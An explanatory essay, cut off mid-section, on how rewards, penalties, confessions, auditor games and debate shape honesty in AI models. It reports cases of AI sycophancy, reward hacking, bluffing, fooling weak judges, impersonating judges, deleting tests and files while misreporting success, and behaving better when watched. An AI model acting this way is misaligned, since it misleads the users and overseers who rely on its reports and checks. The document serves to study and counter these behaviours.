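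### Honest ratings and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added an extra reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

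Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company went ahead because the users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

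OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anybody rated dishonestly. Imagine a user who tells ChatGPT that she plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. It calls the plan brave and brilliant, and she sincerely gives the answer a thumbs-up. Training on many such ratings makes ChatGPT more likely to praise the next user who wants reassurance. An incentive-compatible scheme would collect the same thumbs-up. Taking the median rating wouldn't help either if most users like being praised.

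Her rating honestly reported how the answer felt at the time, but it was poor evidence of whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Paid raters can make similar mistakes when they lack the knowledge or time to check an answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models trained on people's judgements often give more weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user than to its correctness.

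OpenAI responded by promising to test for flattery before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good. It did not try to make users more truthful.

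## Do rewards for honesty and penalties for cheating work on AI models?

ChatGPT learned to flatter because flattering answers earned thumbs-ups. Language models also learn to guess, because most tests give marks for a lucky guess and none for saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

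Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model A knows the answers to 70 of them and says "I don't know" to the rest. Model B knows the same 70, guesses the other 30 and gets 6 right. If the test only counts right answers, B scores 76 to A's 70, despite giving 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer with invented details.

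### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the threshold is 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, apparently by mistake.) A model that has a probability q of being right then expects to score

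q − 3(1 − q)

The expected score for answering is 0.2 if the model is 80% likely to be right, −0.6 if it is 60% likely, and zero at 75%. The model therefore gets the best expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. Under this rule, B's score falls to 76 − 3 × 24 = 4, while A still gets 70. A threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9, and a threshold of zero removes it, as in ordinary marking.

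Like Brier's score, the rule gives a model its best average score when it is honest, but the model only has to decide whether to answer, not give a probability. The threshold has to be stated because a cautious model does best under a harsh penalty and a bold one under a mild penalty. Stating it lets a single model adjust and do best at every threshold, whereas developers would argue about which penalty was fair if it were hidden. Kalai and colleagues also want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to adopt the rule, because they think a few special tests for false answers would achieve little while all the other tests still reward guessing.

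Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience, do deduct points for wrong answers. He, He and colleagues (2026) used AA-Omniscience as one of eight benchmarks in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained a model to follow stated confidence thresholds. Earlier researchers had tried this by putting a random threshold in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty, but their model answered about as often whatever the threshold was.

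He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, four times wrongly and four times with "I don't know", which scores 0. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each "I don't know" counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1. If the penalty is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 again, and the harsher penalty has no extra effect.

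When He and colleagues dropped the division, the penalties at high thresholds became so large that they risked destabilising training. The researchers therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high thresholds during training, which doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile. A model with 4 billion parameters then did respond to the threshold. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. At those rates, wrong answers per 100 questions would fall from about 26 to 10, and right answers from about 55 to 41.

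The incentive only partly worked. The model was right 81% of the time when asked to be right 90% of the time. At that accuracy, with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it would have scored better by never answering.

### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted Brier's penalty, the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model is 60% likely to be right and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

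The point awarded for a right answer is essential. With Brier's penalty alone, the same honest model would expect to lose 0.24, whereas a model that gave an absurd answer and claimed 0% confidence would lose nothing. Unlike Brier's forecasters, who could not choose the weather, a language model chooses the answer on which it is scored, so a proper scoring rule that encourages it to report its confidence honestly may also encourage it to give answers that are sure to be wrong.

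*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, under certain rewards, some models became less accurate and said "I don't know" more often, which the experiment counted as a wrong answer. Rewards designed to remove the advantage of being wrong generally reduced this.

*CalibraRL* (2026) combines a reward for correctness, a Brier-style penalty, and a reward for abstaining that depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Across two models and three sets of questions, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 30.8%.

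### When the reward can't check every answer

All these rewards require knowing the correct answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when the designer can check only one kind of answer. They asked small models whether a computer program was correct. A test can confirm a bug if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail, but tests can't confirm that a program is correct. A designer who wants models to give both verdicts may therefore have to reward "correct" without checking it.

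Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.5 for an unchecked answer of "correct", and 1 for answering "buggy" if its example works. If it can find a working example 40% of the time, its expected reward is 0.4 for trying and 0.5 for bluffing with "correct". In the experiments, models usually learned to bluff when bluffing had a clearly higher expected reward at the start. When honest attempts had the higher expected reward at the start, no run ended in bluffing, though some drifted towards it before recovering.

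Close to the break-even point, the way the designer rewarded honest attempts also mattered. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the rate at which the untrained model's attempts would have passed the check, so both gave the same average reward at first. In one comparison, where an honest attempt was worth 95% as much as a bluff, all four models under the lottery ended up bluffing. All four models under the real check also started to bluff, but their attempts kept improving until they brought more reward than bluffing. These models ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems. A designer who compares only the current rewards for each choice would miss this difference, because training also changes how much reward a model can get later.

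Larger rewards for honesty help only up to a point. When the reward for an honest attempt was three times the reward for a bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, a model that got 70% of its school maths problems right mostly stopped answering when the reward for saying "I don't know" was high enough.

In one set of runs that ended in bluffing, the researchers could still read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity with a detector they had fitted before training. The model still computed the correct verdict, but training had changed what it reported.

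### Paying a model to confess

If an answer can hide something the model has worked out, a laboratory could ask for a separate account and reward only its honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It goes like this:

1. The model answers a user in the ordinary way.
2. A system message asks it for a report. The report lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and points out any uncertainties.
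3. A separate model scores the report for honesty and completeness.
4. That score trains the model to write better reports, and never raises or lowers the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward from cheating and can earn more by admitting it. If admitting it lowered the main reward, the model would have a reason to deny it. Four OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in without giving up its gains.

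In one example, a user asked for a letter in the voice of a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't do this, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. In the confession, it admitted that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words and that it had failed to follow the instruction.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so a low figure can come from good behaviour as well as from frank confessions. The figure would be 4.4% if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases and hid one violation in ten, or if it misbehaved in 11% and hid four in ten.

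In one run, OpenAI deliberately used a weak, easily fooled model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to trick this judge, so its answers got worse while appearing to improve. But its confessions got more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent cover story. Suppose the judge accepts a false denial half the time and an admission that points to the evidence 90% of the time. Admitting the fault then earns more reward on average, even though the judge is easy to fool. The judge only has to check the fault it has been shown, rather than find it.

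When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. Training seemed to make the confessions slightly worse in tests of whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid an unwelcome consequence. The model often admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them.

### Is a confession honest, or just easy?

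Critics replied that honesty may be the easiest way to earn the reward only while models are bad at predicting what a judge will notice. A more capable model could admit to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. Suppose the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting subtle tampering, and a 1 in 20 chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it down. As in Becker's model of crime, the penalty must be larger when detection is less likely. Here, the model does better by staying silent unless the penalty for an omission is more than 50 times what it loses when it is misunderstood.

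OpenAI's researchers answered that they were trying heavier penalties for omissions and judges with more computing power than the model being judged. Another suggestion was for trainers to plant opportunities to cheat, so that they can tell whether a confession is complete. This could work well until models learn to tell planted opportunities from real ones.

It is also unclear how much dishonesty there was to remove. The researchers also found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions the model made before this training, so the training may have made it more thorough without making it more honest. The run with the weak judge is better evidence, because the model learned to deceive the judge and still confessed. But OpenAI did not repeat that run without the reward for confessing, so we don't know how often the model would have confessed anyway.

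A later replication used the same kind of word-counting task and a model with only 8 billion parameters. Training also made this model's confessions more honest, and they stayed honest when the prompt included a warning that failed answers would count against it. When the model was instructed to claim full success regardless of the result, it confessed honestly only about 3% of the time. In a related test, most false claims disappeared when untrained models had to number every word before confessing, which supports the view that many false confessions are honest mistakes. But the replication rewarded confessions using exact word counts, so it didn't test whether the method works with a judge that can be fooled.

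Researchers at Anthropic tried several ways of training a separate output only for honesty. None worked better than training the model to be more honest in its ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honesty training from the main model more fully by storing an honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the main model answers. Training the persona therefore can't make the main model worse at its job, whereas training a model to confess could in principle.

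Models don't reliably admit to cheating without special training. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Telling models not to cheat

A warning is the easiest deterrent to apply. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure for any of them, even if the answer was right. The researchers used an AI judge and a pattern-matching program to look for cheating in all 1,518 runs, and a person settled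 the remaining disagreements.

| | No warning | Plain instruction | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which models tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The warnings didn't stop models from solving puzzles. Models that no longer took a shortcut sometimes found the answer properly.

Cheating rose in some models. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 of the 23 tasks with no warning, 16 with the plain instruction and none with the severe warning. In a blog post with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models in which a warning increased cheating. The full paper is more cautious. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that differences of up to four tasks could be due to chance. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash was larger, but it was no longer statistically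 significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The fall from 33.0% to 8.5% is much too large to dismiss in this way, but it may not be deterrence in Becker's sense. Without a warning, the models could use every tool they had, and nobody had told them that looking up a solution was against the rules. The warnings gave them both the rule and a threat. The models were also not being trained, so no punishment could change how they behaved next time. Some of the fall probably came from models following a rule they hadn't been given before.

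### Punishing cheating during training

Penalising a model during training does change it, but if the penalty is for visible signs of cheating, the model may learn to hide those signs and keep cheating.

A false positive can also do more damage in training than in a single test. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and a flag for cheating subtracts 10. If the detector wrongly flags more than 10% of honest programs, the model scores higher on average by writing nothing.

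*hacktrace* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating in models learning to write code. One used a detector trained on examples of cheating and honest behaviour, and the other relied on the model's self-report. Late in training, 0.1% of passing solutions involved cheating under the detector penalty, compared with 1.6% under the self-report penalty. In a harder version, where some tests contradicted the task, neither penalty was clearly better at preventing cheating. But the model produced honest, working programs in about 20% of its attempts under the detector penalty and 16% under the self-report penalty, because models under the self-report penalty sometimes stopped producing a solution at all. A trainer who looked only at the cheating rate would have missed this difference.

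### Giving permission to cheat

A designer can also keep the reward the same and change what the training prompt allows. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in real training. Once the model was cheating successfully on more than about 2% of its attempts, it also began to behave worse on all six of their tests for other kinds of misconduct.

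The researchers then changed the prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the same misconduct elsewhere. They think a model rewarded for doing something forbidden may learn that it is a system that does forbidden things. If the prompt permits the same act, the model is only following instructions.

If parents at the Haifa day-care centres took the fine as permission to be late, then permission backfired there. But permitting a model to cheat can be a useful fallback for a laboratory that knows its tests have loopholes and can't find them all. This limits the harm from cheating but doesn't prevent it, so the model still learns to cheat on coding tasks.

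### How much do the newest models cheat?

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than rival models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that each model tried every variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

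The table includes a few figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
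| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twenty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same month, so being new doesn't by itself explain a low rate. The differences between developers suggest that training matters a lot, but the figures don't show which methods lowered the rates, so they are not evidence that confessions or any other design described here was responsible.

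A low cheating rate may also mean that a model can detect when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in a test environment, but only 7% of the time when the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and they cover only one environment, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it is told that its behaviour is being measured.

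Cheating rates also vary a great deal between tests. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave them the same score. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covered 13 earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated. A developer could make its model look good by choosing the test that suited it best.

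Records of real work avoid some of these problems, because nobody set up the task to catch the model out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented how well it had done. One agent that was asked to update a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, then reported with a green tick that it had updated them all. These sessions predate the newest models, so they don't show whether the low rates in Gray Swan's tests carry over to ordinary work.

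## Can AI models be set to check one another?

A coding agent may delete a test and report that it has updated all the tests. People can't read everything such agents produce, so a laboratory may use a second model to catch false reports. But the second model also learns from rewards. If checking carries a penalty and nearly everything it checks turns out to be fine, it may learn to stop checking.

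### A game between a solver and an auditor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem as a game. A solver gives either an honest answer or a wrong but persuasive one, and an auditor decides whether to have it checked.

The solver gets its full reward for an honest answer and for any answer that is not audited. If an audit exposes a wrong answer, the solver's reward falls by an amount called the reward gap. A wrong answer also brings the solver some extra gain, for instance because earlier training favoured answers that sound plausible. Every audit reduces the auditor's payoff. Catching a wrong answer raises that payoff, while a false positive, when the answer was honest, reduces it further.

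Suppose a catch is worth 1, an audit costs 0.2, a false positive costs another 0.6, the gain from cheating is 0.5 and the reward gap is 2. If the solver is honest with probability h, the average audit earns the auditor

(1 − h) × 1 − h × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.8 − 1.6h

This is zero when h is 50%. If the solver is honest more often than that, the auditor does better by never auditing, and if it is honest less often, the auditor does better by always auditing. The solver makes a similar calculation. If the auditor checks a share a of answers, cheating earns 0.5 − 2a, which is zero when a is 25%. The only equilibrium is therefore for the solver to be honest half the time and the auditor to check a quarter of the answers. In general,

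honesty rate = (catch reward − audit cost) ÷ (catch reward + false-positive cost)

audit rate = gain from cheating ÷ reward gap

Doubling the reward gap to 4 makes getting caught twice as bad, but the audit rate halves to 12.5% and the solver still cheats half the time. If the bigger penalty made the solver cheat less, audits would lower the auditor's expected reward, so the auditor would stop and cheating would be safe again. In Becker's model of crime, a bigger penalty does deter, because the chance of getting caught doesn't fall in response.

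To get more honesty in equilibrium, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the catch reward from 1 to 3 lifts the honesty rate to 2.8 ÷ 3.6, or about 78%. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and it is only partly true of people. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

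### Changing the rewards before the models settle

Models in training may never reach the equilibrium. If the solver is always honest, the auditor loses 0.8 on each audit, so training pushes it to stop auditing. The solver can then gain 0.5 by cheating at no risk, so it starts to cheat. The auditor now gains 0.8 on each audit, so it resumes auditing, and the solver becomes honest again.

The designer would like to stop this cycle where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely has to check. That point isn't an equilibrium, but models change gradually in training, so Agarwal and colleagues try to keep them near it by adjusting the rewards as the models learn. Their controller chooses from eight tables of rewards, including one that gives the solver a larger reward for declining to answer and one that gives the auditor a larger reward for catches. It trains the solver and then the auditor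 under the chosen table, and scores both on problems not used in training. It then chooses again, favouring tables that have done well recently or that it hasn't tried often.

The researchers tested this on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent. The table shows wrong programs as a share of all attempts, including those where the solver declined. That share was 61.9% at the start.

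| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, one of the eight tables throughout | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% with the simple fixed ones.

The run that used the same reward table throughout failed as the theory suggests. As the solver improved, the auditor lost its incentive to look for bugs, and midway through training it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Under that table, a wrong program that went uncaught earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver had no incentive to stop guessing.

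Much of the improvement under changing rewards came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver solved fewer problems overall than the one trained on simple fixed rewards. It also did worse than the untrained model on the designer's scale, which gives 0.5 for an error the auditor catches and 0.1 for declining. But the solver chose sensibly what to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all problems. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining was far less selective and declined 97.5% of the main test problems.

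Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the difference may be luck. It is also unclear how much the controller learned, because by the end it had used each table 8 to 11 times and its estimates of the tables' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards may have helped more than choosing them well. A run that picked tables at random would have tested this, but their main comparisons didn't include one.

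### When there is no answer key

In this experiment, ready-made tests showed whether each program was correct. Most work people would like to hand over to AI has no such tests, so the designer needs a judge. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending the judge every answer the auditor flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The auditor then can't hide the solver's errors by not flagging them.

Suppose the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers it receives and 20% of the right ones. If the auditor sends it 40% of all wrong answers and 10% of all right ones, a wrong answer is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected than a right one. With a reward gap of 2, the expected penalty for cheating is 0.6, which is enough to deter a solver that would gain 0.5 from it. But if the auditor sends 10% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, the judge rejects 8% of both kinds,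 so the penalty does not deter cheating.

This scheme is still a proposal, and it does not explain how a judge who knows less than the solver could reach 80%.

### Two models argue before a weaker judge

One approach is to have another strong model argue the opposite case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model said the most true and useful things, and one wins what the other loses. They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

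Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,600 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can catch Alice's lie by checking whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes below a million.

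A judge who can only check a single model's answers is limited to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. In theory, with perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading.

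Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a judge. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he knew how many primes there were in each half. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error without either side knowing where the error was. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

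Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to find a factor to say which, and she can't.

An honest debater can't ask the judge to reject any argument she distrusts, because her opponent could then ask him to reject hers. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random will miss the error 99.9% of the time. He would have to check a great many steps to tell this argument from an honest one with no errors.

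Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might not be fooled by the RSA example, because factoring is so obviously harder than the quick test. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these looked much like honest arguments. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

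### Rules that don't require finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. This is like requiring a programmer to document every line of code in advance, instead of defending only the lines a reviewer questions.

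*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets debaters go back to arguing about one part at a time. Alice splits her argument into claims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error.

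Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and still says that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't improve on.

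The main drawback is that Bob can defeat an honest argument if its conclusion depends on every one of many uncertain claims, by doubting each of them a little. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority stands even if one study in ten turns out to be flawed. Bob also needs a lot of computation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to present only a few claims at a time.

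A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected theorem concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives simpler rules for the same stable problems and restores a stronger guarantee, a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other does.

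These theorems show that good strategies exist, but a laboratory also needs its training process to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on supervising stronger models should centre on learning.

Even a model that wins a debate honestly may use it for another purpose. For example, a model asked whether a drug is safe could win with true evidence that it chose to make a rival drug look bad. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a version of this problem under the 2023 rules, which require debaters to state probabilities that are accurate only within a margin. A debater can adjust each probability slightly to convey information about something else without hurting its chances of winning, and the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking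 for small errors that persist from round to round, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Does debate help real judges?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. People judging alone chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards).

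Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the judges were still wrong fairly often after hearing both sides. Groups of people did better with a weighted vote, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer and another criticised or endorsed it. Hearing both copies rather than only the proposer improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

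In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but it suggests an easy check before using debate, which is to measure whether the critic beats the judge on questions with known answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

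### Training models to debate

Those experiments used debate to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, as Irving and colleagues originally intended. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both solver and critic on maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

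Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues have a good argument that the steadier accuracy matters more. A laboratory with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

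The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate but the critic still fooled the judge with spurious objections.

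With a weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training with a weak judge than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. All of these results come from maths, where false objections are easier to refute than in arguments about policy or taste.

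### What the judge and the models must be like

The solver-auditor game can work with a fallible judge, but it needs more audits. If the judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the audit rate that deters cheating in the first example rises from 25% to 0.5 ÷ ((0.8 − 0.2) × 2), or about 42%. In a debate, the judge settles smaller questions, and in theory only the last small step. But both debaters have a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses, so a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, can do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

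Debate doesn't require two independent models. Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles, and Carro and colleagues used two copies of another. Suppose both copies tend to answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but one of them works out that it is Canberra. Peer prediction could lower that copy's score for giving the correct answer, but in a debate it can win by proving the other wrong. If neither copy arrives at Canberra, neither will object, and the judge will see both confidently give the same wrong answer.

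The solver and auditor in the coding experiment also started as the same model, so they probably missed many of the same bugs. Their rewards were not directly opposed either. In the run that kept one table throughout, the solver earned a small reward for each wrong program that escaped, and the auditor lost nothing by staying silent. This required no planning by either model, but models able to collude would benefit from this kind of arrangement.

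## What happened when AI companies competed on a public leaderboard?

AI companies compete for visitors' votes on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then reveals which models they were.

Arena can't just rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes. A model rated x beats a model rated y with probability

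1 ÷ (1 + 10^((y − x)/400))

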